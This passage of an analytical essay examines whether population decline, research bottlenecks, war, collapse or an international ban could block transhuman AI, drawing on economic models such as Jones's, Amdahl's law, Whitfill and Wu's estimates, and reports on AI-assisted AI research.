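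(dA/dt) ÷ A = α × N × A^(−β),

where α is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues used an equation of the same form for AI algorithms, with computation in place of people.

Because N shrinks exponentially, all the research that people will ever do adds up to a finite amount. Knowledge therefore approaches a fixed ceiling:

final knowledge ÷ present knowledge = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β),

where g is the rate at which knowledge is growing now. If g and η are both 1 percent and β is 3, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Jones measures knowledge by its effect on productivity, so the average person would end up 59 percent richer than today, and incomes would then stagnate while the population dwindled. With an allowance for duplicated work and a β of 2, he gets about 90 percent. A slower decline raises the ceiling, but not by much.

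| Yearly decline in population | Total effort, in years at today's rate | Final knowledge ÷ present knowledge | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1.36 | 28 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.59 | 49 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 1.91 | 86 |
| 0.25% | 400 | 2.35 | 148 |
| None | no limit | no limit | – |

The last row shows that a low population and a falling one have very different effects. With a constant population, knowledge would take 233 years to double on these assumptions, but it would never stop growing.

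Jones also found that a population decline can reach a point where it is no longer worth reversing. When people decide how many children to have, they ignore how those children's ideas would benefit everyone else, so a government could do good by subsidising births. But as knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, each additional child adds proportionately less to what people know. In his example, if a society waits to act until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy lets the population shrink towards zero. Jones stresses that his results are not a forecast.

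The model assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones mentions Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, although the economist Michael Kremer thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole. Forgetting would make a long decline much worse. If effort shrinks by 1 percent a year and 1 percent of the accumulated new work also decays each year, the stock of new work peaks after a century at about 37 years' worth of work at the initial rate, then shrinks.

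### Whether the ceiling is high enough

The ceiling blocks transhuman intelligence only if people need more knowledge than it allows. In Jones's model, multiplying present knowledge by K takes

R = (K^β − 1) ÷ (βg)

years of effort at today's rate. With the same values for β and g, 10 percent more knowledge takes 11 years, 20 percent takes 24, and twice as much takes 233. A decline of 1 percent a year supplies 100 years' worth in total, so it would block a project that needed twice today's knowledge but not one that needed 20 percent more. A decline of 0.25 percent a year would supply enough for either.

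Knowledge about AI has been growing much faster than knowledge in general. For algorithms, g is about 1.25 by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. If effort shrank by 1 percent a year from now on, algorithms could become at most 126 times as efficient as they are now if β is 1, and only about 7 times as efficient if β is 3, as in the whole economy. At the recent pace, developers would reach the higher ceiling in about four years and the lower one in less than two. The ceilings are low because the recent pace depends on effort growing every year, and a long decline would end that growth. Nobody knows whether either ceiling is below the transhuman level. New chips would add to the gains from algorithms, as long as people could still make chips.

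The decline also hasn't started yet. If effort stayed at today's rate until 2056 and then shrank by 1 percent a year, the total would equal 130 years of effort at today's rate. If the decline began in the mid-2080s, the total would be about 160 years.

A decline also can't last for ever without ending in extinction, which the thesis doesn't cover. At 1 percent a year, 10 billion people become one person in about 2,300 years. Extinction could come well before that because, as Geruso and Spears (2023) point out, a small population might not survive a threat that a larger one could. If the population settled at a low level, its research effort would keep accumulating unless people forgot things as fast as they learned them. Eighty million people, with the same share of them in research as today, would supply 1 percent of today's effort. If 1 percent of their accumulated work were lost each year,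 the total would never exceed what today's researchers do in one year. A small society that survives for ever but keeps losing knowledge is therefore a clearer case of a block than a population that shrinks to nothing.

### Hanson's innovation halt

Robin Hanson, who collected the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, predicts that falling fertility will make innovation "grind to a halt", perhaps for many centuries. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* (Overcoming Bias), he assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. In his simple model, the economy grows at this rate for another 30 years and then shrinks for ever.

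A shrinking economy that halves every H years produces a finite total. A growing economy of the same initial size, with a doubling time of D years, would produce that total in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. With about 1.5 children per woman, H is 60 and T is about 43. Adding the first 30 years gives 73 more years' worth of innovation at the pace of a growing economy. Hanson's other assumptions about fertility give 58 and 92 years.

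These totals allow for more research than they appear to, because a growing economy does more research every year. In the 73-year case, all future output adds up to about 250 years of output at today's level. If research gets a constant share of that output, total research effort under Hanson's forecast is two and a half times what it would be under an immediate decline of 1 percent a year.

Hanson also expects innovation only to pause, and to restart some time after fertility recovers. But he suspects that a culture of innovation might be hard to revive after a long absence. A reader of his post replied that, historically, innovation had made population growth possible more than the reverse, and that with much better institutions a far smaller population could innovate more than people do today. Hanson answered that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without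 much success.

### More children or more researchers

Fertility could recover. Governments could pay parents more, but Hanson argues in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* (Overcoming Bias) that nearly every past culture with fertility this low failed to raise it again. Jones mentions the possibility that groups with many children will eventually make up most of the population. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. A group of a million people that grew by 2 percent a year would reach a billion in about 350 years.

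Hanson thinks lasting groups of this kind are rare, but over many centuries a single one would be enough. Its members would also have to take up research without giving up large families. Israel as a whole combines the two, with nearly three children per woman and the world's highest research spending as a share of output. An endless decline requires every group on Earth to stay below replacement, which is much less likely than a decline of a century or two.

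A larger share of people could also go into research. The world has roughly nine million researchers, or about one person in 900, while South Korea has about one in 110. If every country matched South Korea, research effort would rise about eightfold. If it then fell by 1 percent a year, it would take two centuries to return to today's level, and the total research done over all future years would equal 800 years of work at today's rate instead of 100. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones asking how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors.

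However, the gain would happen only once, and rich countries have already used part of it. The same page cites a calculation that temporary changes account for 1.7 percentage points of the American economy's roughly 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s. South Korea is also an awkward model because its fertility rate, below 0.8 children per woman, is among the lowest in the world.

### Machines that replace researchers

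Jones names AI as another way to avoid stagnation, and Hanson agrees that cheap human-level AI would allow growth to continue. The effect depends on whether AI helps researchers or replaces them. If it makes every researcher five times as productive while the population falls by 1 percent a year, total future research effort rises from 100 years' worth at today's rate to 500, and Jones's ceiling on knowledge rises from 1.59 to 2.52 times the present level. A ceiling remains because every discovery still needs a person, and the number of people is falling towards zero.

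Suppose machines can do research without people, but only 5 percent as much as today's researchers do. Each century they add five years' worth of today's research effort, and they never stop, so the total has no upper limit. Stagnation would therefore delay transhuman intelligence rather than prevent it, if even weak machines could work without a human partner and keep what they learn.

The machines would also need a supply of chips. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, it would fall by nine tenths in about 230 years, and a chip factory would cost about as much to build but have a tenth of the customers. Machines that could prove theorems but couldn't run factories would decline along with the people who maintained them. To avoid this, they would have to take over the factory and maintenance work too, or become cheap and durable enough for a much smaller society to keep them running.

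Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before the decline went too far. He has a point, because this reply to him is partly circular. A machine that could replace every kind of researcher would already be close to a transhuman intelligence, so defenders of the thesis can't assume that it will arrive in time. But machines could prevent a block without replacing every kind of researcher, if they could carry on AI research and keep their own hardware running. OpenAI's automated "research intern" is already a step towards machines that can carry on AI research.

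Machines also have plenty of time to improve. Even if the population peaks in 2056 and then falls by 1 percent a year, it would take until about 2125 to halve. The decline would block transhuman intelligence only if people failed to build self-sufficient machine researchers throughout that century, while the world still had billions of people, and kept failing in each smaller generation that followed.

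## Bottlenecks in research: compute, experiments and human labour

Machines that can do research could speed up work on their successors. In the 1990s, this idea led to an argument that progress would become infinitely fast within four years. Critics reply that research also needs things that faster thinking doesn't supply, such as chips, experiments and human decisions. The scarcest of these is a bottleneck, which limits how much a project gains from more of everything else. According to the fourth premise, bottlenecks delay transhuman intelligence but do not block it.

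### The doubling argument

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky started from the fact that human researchers doubled the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that computers as capable as those researchers take over the work. They also need two years for the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years of their own time but only one year by the calendar. The one after that takes six months, and the total is

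2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time computing power is infinite. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, infinite growth in finite time, and not in Vinge's sense. The philosopher Toby Ord traces the argument back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who published a version in 1985, according to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

In the mailing-list message *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) called Yudkowsky's passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he asked whose computing power was supposed to determine how fast hardware improves. If all human brains count, hardware should have improved faster and faster as the population grew, yet for most of history it didn't improve at all. If only hardware researchers count, doubling times should have shrunk as the industry hired more of them. Hanson asked whether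 anyone had figures, and those that Bloom and colleagues later published support his objection, because the doubling time held steady while research effort multiplied.

Yudkowsky replied within three hours, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He wrote that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said the scenario wasn't even plausible, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that the machines would have exactly human abilities. He still considered it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought. He also claimed that he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, given a brain's worth of computing power and the help of a Manhattan Project. Nobody tested that claim, but neither it nor the thesis depends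 on endless doubling.

Ten years later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky himself gave a good example of a bottleneck. He imagined giving engineers at the chipmaker Intel much faster or much slower computers. He expected the 18-month doubling time to change to perhaps 17 or 19 months, because computing power was not what limited their work.

### What infinite growth requires

Ord's paper gives the exact conditions for infinite growth. He divides self-improvement into rounds, in each of which AI helps to build a better AI. Let Aₙ be the machines' capability after n rounds and Tₙ the time that round n takes, which he calls the generation time. His singularity theorem states that capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

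- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- the gains in A from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Each round adds only a finite amount of capability, so infinite capability requires infinitely many rounds. These fit into a finite time only if their lengths have a finite sum. Even then, the gains could shrink so fast that capability approached a ceiling, but the second condition rules this out.

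The doubling argument meets both conditions, because its rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. But the length of the rounds has to fall towards zero quickly. If they lasted 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and capability would stay finite at every date, however much each round added.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system. Designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that etch today's chips could take decades. If no round in Yudkowsky's scenario could take less than a month, growth would be extremely fast but always finite, with computing power at 64 times its original level after four years and about 260,000 times after five.

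The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows how much the speed of growth depends on the time between generations. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi ran a pile of uranium and graphite in which each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out only after a delay. If all of them had come out at once, the same growth factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

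Transhuman intelligence requires only a finite level of capability. Suppose, for illustration, that machines must become eight times as capable as they were at some starting point, which takes three doublings. On Yudkowsky's schedule, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, this takes 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 years. If every doubling takes two years, it takes six years. If each doubling takes twice as long as the last because the problems get harder, it takes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years. All three schedules reach the required level, though only the first leads to a mathematical singularity.

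The same point applies to a series of blog posts by CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, which argue that exponential growth need not amount to an explosion. A savings account that pays 1 percent grows exponentially, but nobody gets suddenly rich from it. The posts add that computing power has improved roughly ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. Both examples count against a sudden transformation, but slow exponential growth only delays a large change. Even at 1 percent a year, the account would grow eightfold in about 210 years.

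Ord points out that some measures of AI can become infinite without the AI becoming more capable than a human in general. METR's time horizon would be infinite for a model that never failed at the kinds of computer task in the test, even if it learned slowly from experience or had no original ideas. Unlimited computing power might not help much in work where no program can check the answers. An infinite quantity in a mathematical model therefore doesn't prove that transhuman intelligence will follow, any more than a finite one rules it out.

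### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. If machines make a share p of the work s times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When s grows without limit, the term p/s disappears and the overall gain can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). If machines can speed up 95 percent of research, for example, the most they can achieve is a 20-fold gain, because the other 5 percent takes as long as before. The last column of the table applies this limit to a project that would take 30 years at today's pace.

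| Share of the work that machines speed up | Gain if that share becomes 10 times as fast | Gain if it takes no time at all | Shortest time for 30 years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 15 years |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 6 years |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 18 months |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | about 4 months |

Making programming much faster may speed up research as a whole far less. Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code by 2026, up from less than 5 percent before the preview of the company's coding tool, and code output per person rose eightfold, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from writing code by hand to using agents that edit whole files. If programming took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, research as a whole would become only about 1.8 times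 as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because eight times as much code is not necessarily eight times as useful.

Amdahl's limit can also be too low, since it holds only if nothing speeds up the remaining work. People whose tasks machines have taken over can help with the tasks that are left. In the best case, everyone moves to the last 5 percent, which then also goes 20 times as fast, and the overall gain is 400-fold. That is realistic for checking results, which many people can do at once, but not for a three-month training run, which extra people can't shorten.

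### How easily one input replaces another

Economists describe the same problem with a production function, a formula for how much people can produce from given inputs. For AI research the main inputs are computation for experiments, K, and the labour of people or machines, L. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is constant and both inputs have equal weight, research output is

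F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

F = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/K + ½ × 1/L).

Suppose that K stays fixed at 1. When L is also 1, so that labour matches the available computation, output is 1. With a hundred times as much labour, output is 1.98, and no amount of labour can more than double it. This is Amdahl's law in another form, with half the work speeding up and the other half staying at the same speed.

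The scarce input sets a ceiling on output only when the elasticity, σ, is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much research. When σ is 2, the same increase in labour produces about 30 times as much.

Output here means research per year, so the ceiling limits the speed of research, not what people eventually discover. If unlimited machine labour only doubles that speed, a ten-year project still takes five years.

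### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They divided production into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them. As machines improve, the automated tasks become cheap and most spending goes to the others. This has already happened with farming, which is still essential but now employs very few people in rich countries. Growth then depends on the essential tasks that are hard to improve, which economists call weak links.

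Automation can still sustain growth in this model if machines keep taking over some of the remaining tasks. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the automated tasks take almost no time. If the whole workforce is spread over the remaining share m of tasks, output is proportional to 1/m². Cutting that share from 10 percent to 5 percent quadruples output. But if machines never take over the last 5 percent, growth from this source stops there. Aghion and colleagues found that full automation could in some cases produce infinite output in finite time, but that a lasting bottleneck would prevent this.

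In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American history. In their projection, automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but slowly, and weak links are a main reason for the slow pace. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. The projection relies on automation continuing much as it did in the past, but AI that learns new tasks quickly could change that pattern.

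In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. Unlike Vinge, he used the word to mean a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth. If computers can easily replace other inputs, businesses should spend a growing share of their money on them as they get cheaper, capital should take a growing share of national income, and productivity should rise faster and faster. Most of his tests were negative. A few indicators, such as capital's share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

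During the AI boom, spending on data centres has risen far above its earlier trend, the kind of change in investment that Nordhaus's tests are meant to detect. The productivity test still seems negative, since Carollo and colleagues found only a small effect so far. But neither result settles whether transhuman intelligence is possible. A machine could outthink everyone in most fields and still hardly affect growth figures, because growth would be limited by the time it takes to build houses and power lines and to run medical trials.

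### What the AI companies' own spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives an estimate for AI research itself, based on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of its 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes estimates of staff numbers, average wages, the price of renting chips and the computation used in research.

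Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of computation, a company has a reason to use more computation per employee, and the size of the response reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r).

Here H is human labour, w is the wage and r is the price of computation. The first version of the model gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that when wages rise 10 percent relative to computing costs, companies use about 28 percent more computation per employee. If that estimate is right, labour and computation can easily replace each other, and a large number of machine researchers could greatly speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips.

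In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research computation divided by the computation in its training runs. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the leading models, and each test needs more computation as those models grow. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

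The two versions give opposite results because they use different prices. The price of a unit of computation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if computation could replace labour. The price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages because experiments became much larger. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if labour could not replace them.

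The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation at most companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version is also sensitive to how the price of computation is calculated. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but their conclusion depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

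Whitfill and Wu also worked out when machine researchers would make algorithms improve explosively with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the benefit of extra machine labour has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas for growth to explode. If σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, and growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

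Algorithms would still improve without an explosion, and the dispute over σ is about how fast. On the earlier assumptions for a fixed amount of computation, with β equal to 1, they improve 13.5-fold in ten years. If σ is zero, machine labour doesn't shorten that time. If σ is 0.5 and unlimited machine labour doubles the speed of research, the same improvement takes five years. If σ is above 1, machine labour makes a far larger difference.

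### Evidence from 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two interpretations of AI's growing part in AI research. Some observers think full automation is on the way, while others regard AI as one more software tool, like those programmers have always used. The evidence from 2026 partly supports both views.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the research with people still involved. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with about that much AI involvement had risen from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes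 still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. These figures fit Amdahl's law, since a lab can automate most of its programming and still have to wait for human decisions.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. He also credited recursive self-improvement with the lab's stronger competitive position (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

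The report and the interview conflict less than they appear to. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. AI help with designing models, preparing data and finding bugs could make releases more frequent without changing the underlying rate of progress much. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to stress the lab's momentum. The report is the better evidence about the months before October, but it can't rule out a speed-up since then.

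METR's November investigation, as summarised by Mowshowitz, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

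A twofold gain in research speed is compatible with very different futures. The gain would already be at its limit if AI had made half of the research almost instant and left the other half unchanged, but no such limit would be apparent if AI had made every part of the work twice as fast. Ord warns more generally that whether growth will explode depends on the whole future relation between capability and progress, so measurements over a short period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion.

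Better judgement about experiments could relieve a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu assumed that machines would be no better than people at learning about large models from small experiments. If a machine learned twice as much from each experiment, that would be equivalent to doubling the chips available for research, and would raise the ceiling set by fixed computation. This probably has a limit, because some facts about large models may show up only in large models.

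Inventing a new method may be harder for machines than choosing experiments within a defined problem. If machines remain weak at invention, human researchers will set the pace and research will speed up less. It can still advance, because people invented the methods behind every current model without much help from machines.

The technologist Ramez Naam has long doubted that machines would improve themselves explosively. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), he argued that large companies already combine thousands of minds with powerful computers. Intel, for example, uses its chips to design better chips, yet this feedback has never caused runaway improvement. In his more recent comparison of benchmarks with company data, agents doing real work fell far short of the projections, which is another reason to doubt that an explosion is imminent. But Intel's chips kept improving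 for decades, so while his example is good evidence that feedback can be gradual, it gives no reason to think that improvement must stop below the transhuman level.

### Limits on speed and limits on level

Ord distinguishes limits on how fast capability can grow from limits on how high it can go. The graph of capability approaches a straight line if capability can gain at most a fixed amount each year, and an exponential curve if it can gain at most a fixed percentage. Both eventually pass any level. A ceiling on capability itself makes the graph flatten out, and if that ceiling is below the transhuman level, capability will never reach that level.

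Most bottlenecks in AI research, such as a minimum generation time, limit its speed. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments per year, and human reviewers limit how many changes a company can approve. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep people overseeing the process, so some of this delay is deliberate. Even without any help from machines, researchers would continue at the human pace that produced today's models.

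Ord also lists possible ceilings on the level of intelligence. Intelligence itself may have a limit, and so may the intelligence that people can get from the energy of one star, but both limits are probably far above the human level. Silicon chips and neural networks may also have limits. The limit for neural networks could be below the transhuman level, since nobody knows how good they can get at tasks whose results can't be reliably checked. In that case, people would have to find another method.

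Missing training data could prevent a model from learning a skill, but the limit is permanent only if nobody can collect the data. For example, if the only useful data on running a company comes from decisions that take five years to play out, faster computation won't produce that data any sooner. But a developer could follow a thousand companies at once and have data from all of them after five years.

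A limit on how fast research advances can become a limit on how far it can go. This could happen if a step has a minimum size, such as a crucial experiment that needs more chips at once than the world ever has. It could also happen if progress decays. Whitfill and Wu mention that a method suited to a small model may work badly on a larger one, so companies lose some of their earlier gains as they scale up. If these losses grew until they matched the new gains, progress would level off. Companies could avoid this loss by keeping their models the same size.

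The most serious case combines very steep diminishing returns with shrinking effort. Yudkowsky described an "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more work. People could build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but it would cost more than it was worth, and millions of copies would achieve little more than one. Suppose that the first step beyond today's machines takes ten years of work at the present rate, and that each further step multiplies the total work required by ten. Steady effort completes the second step after a century and the third after a thousand years. If effort shrinks by 1 percent a year, the total never exceeds a hundred years' worth at the present rate, so the third step is never reached. A bottleneck that would only delay transhuman intelligence under steady effort could therefore help to block it if effort keeps shrinking.

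## War, collapse and prohibition

A nuclear war could halt AI research in a day, and a worldwide ban could halt it even if money and chips were still available. Neither is an economic course, so neither would refute the thesis, though people on both sides often argue as if it would. Vinge wrote that "we cannot prevent the Singularity" because of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. That claim goes well beyond economics, so critics can cite wars and laws as counterexamples.

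### Chalmers's defeaters and Bostrom's conjecture

Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they want it enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He calls unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a lack of resources, situational defeaters. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build more intelligent machines, or a desire to use legal, financial or military means to stop others from building them.

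He could not exclude a war that ended technological progress entirely. He worried less about shortages of resources such as energy, which stop most feedback loops in nature, because he thought foreseeable supplies would last for many generations of machines. He considered motivational defeaters, such as active prevention, the most likely, although it wasn't obvious to him that prevention could succeed indefinitely. Machines more intelligent than people might also decline to build successors, but by then the singularity in Vinge's sense would already have happened.

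Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, if research and development "do not effectively cease". He argues that neglect only postpones a technology, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In the terms of the threshold test, the effort required keeps falling.

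Bostrom saw two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or people might never develop it even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on AI in a world that kept doing other science could be an example of the second. A permanent collapse would leave the conjecture true but useless, because the conjecture applies only if research continues. That condition also has to exclude research that never quite stops but shrinks forever.

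### What a collapse would have to destroy

Every collapse in history has been local, as Bostrom points out, and other advanced societies carried on. Greece lost writing around 1200 BC and regained it some four centuries later by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants at its ancient peak and did not reach a million again until the 1930s. These cases show that recovery can take centuries even with neighbours to learn from, and there is no precedent for recovery from a global collapse.

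A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would probably still leave enough people to develop transhuman intelligence. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That could leave up to three billion people, as many as were alive in 1960, when AI was already a field of research. Bostrom imagines a pandemic that kills 95 percent of humanity and spares a few groups in quarantine. About 400 million people would remain, roughly the world's population in the fifteenth century. If researchers died at the same rate as everyone else, some 450,000 would survive, almost as many as South Korea has now, though they would be scattered and busy finding food.

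A disaster could end the work permanently only if it destroyed something that the survivors and their descendants could not replace. Knowledge is unlikely to be that thing, because libraries on every continent hold copies of the same textbooks. Later generations would still have to rediscover a lot, since much recent work exists only on drives that fail within decades, and the unwritten skills of chip-making would die with the engineers.

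A lack of energy is a better candidate for a barrier to rebuilding. Industry began with coal that miners could reach by hand, and people have burned most of the coal that was easiest to reach. But a recovering society would also have dams, cities full of refined metal, and charcoal, which Brazil still uses to make some of its iron. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but never be able to rebuild from.

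The slowest recovery would start again from farming, which took about 10,000 years to lead to computers the first time. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so it would probably return. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, so the chance of it starting again is harder to estimate. Survivors would at least know from the ruins that it was possible.

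### Repeated ruin

The cycles of disaster and recovery in Vinge's 2007 talk are the hardest case for the thesis, because humanity survives and research always resumes, yet the work may never be finished. Suppose that each civilisation does W years' worth of work before it falls, and that each fall destroys a share f of everything accumulated so far. The amount of work at each peak then approaches

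W ÷ f.

If each civilisation does 50 years' worth of work and each fall destroys 90 percent of the accumulated total, that total never exceeds about 56 years' worth, however many civilisations rise. If each fall destroys only half, the peaks approach 100 years' worth.

A cycle of collapse and recovery could block transhuman intelligence only if it continued forever. Bostrom argues that this would take a very particular cause, one that ruined every advanced civilisation, including the careful and the lucky ones, without ever killing everyone. Technology might be such a cause, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are easier to make than a transhuman mind, so every civilisation would be able to ruin itself before it could build one.

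But a civilisation that can destroy itself will not necessarily do so. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years and in that time have built machines that prove famous theorems. If each civilisation had even a 10 percent chance of building transhuman intelligence before it fell, the chance that 50 in a row all failed would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Such a history would be more likely to end in extinction than to repeat forever.

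### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could damage AI research without destroying civilisation, because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, and a blockade about half as much. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Building costs have risen since, but $350 billion is only about half of what the four largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026.

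Three years is probably too optimistic. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than three years to go from the start of construction to volume production. It had help from experienced Taiwanese engineers, whom a war might kill or trap. The factory began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory.

The existing chips would cover part of the gap. At recent growth rates, manufacturers will sell about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone, and those would last until about 2031. Samsung, Intel and Huawei would also keep making some chips if the war spared their factories. If the loss of Taiwan cut effort by three quarters for ten years, and effort then recovered fully, a project that needed ten years at the 2026 level would take 17.5 years.

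War can also increase the effort, because it raises the value of any advantage over the enemy. Britain built the Colossus computers to break German codes, and the American army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. A war over Taiwan would do permanent damage only if it grew into a nuclear war that ended civilisation.

### Whether a ban could hold

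Vinge's argument from competition implies that a ban in one country would only give another country the lead. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, in a discussion with Chalmers, that the American government wouldn't try to prevent AI beyond the human level, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this reasoning in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that limits on American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and can steal American methods. If they are right, a leader who slows down keeps some of the lead. But followers can still do their own research, so a ban in one country can only delay the work. Vinge's argument is much weaker against a ban that every major power adopts at once, provided each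 can verify that the others are complying.

In the 2010s the science journalist Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Yudkowsky replied that without magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime", he didn't see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. He preferred a secret research project on an island. By 2023 he was calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and saying that countries should be willing to enforce it by bombing illegal data centres. His institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also campaigns for an international halt.

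Ordinary computers are everywhere, but the leading models now need data centres that draw as much power as a city and are difficult to hide. A handful of companies make the chips and the machines that etch them, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Chips also wear out, so a ban on making new ones would gradually reduce the supply available to anyone breaking it.

In 2025 the institute's researchers published a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the computation used for Grok 4. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Working at 40 percent of their peak, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden group of chips below the limit could do little with present methods.

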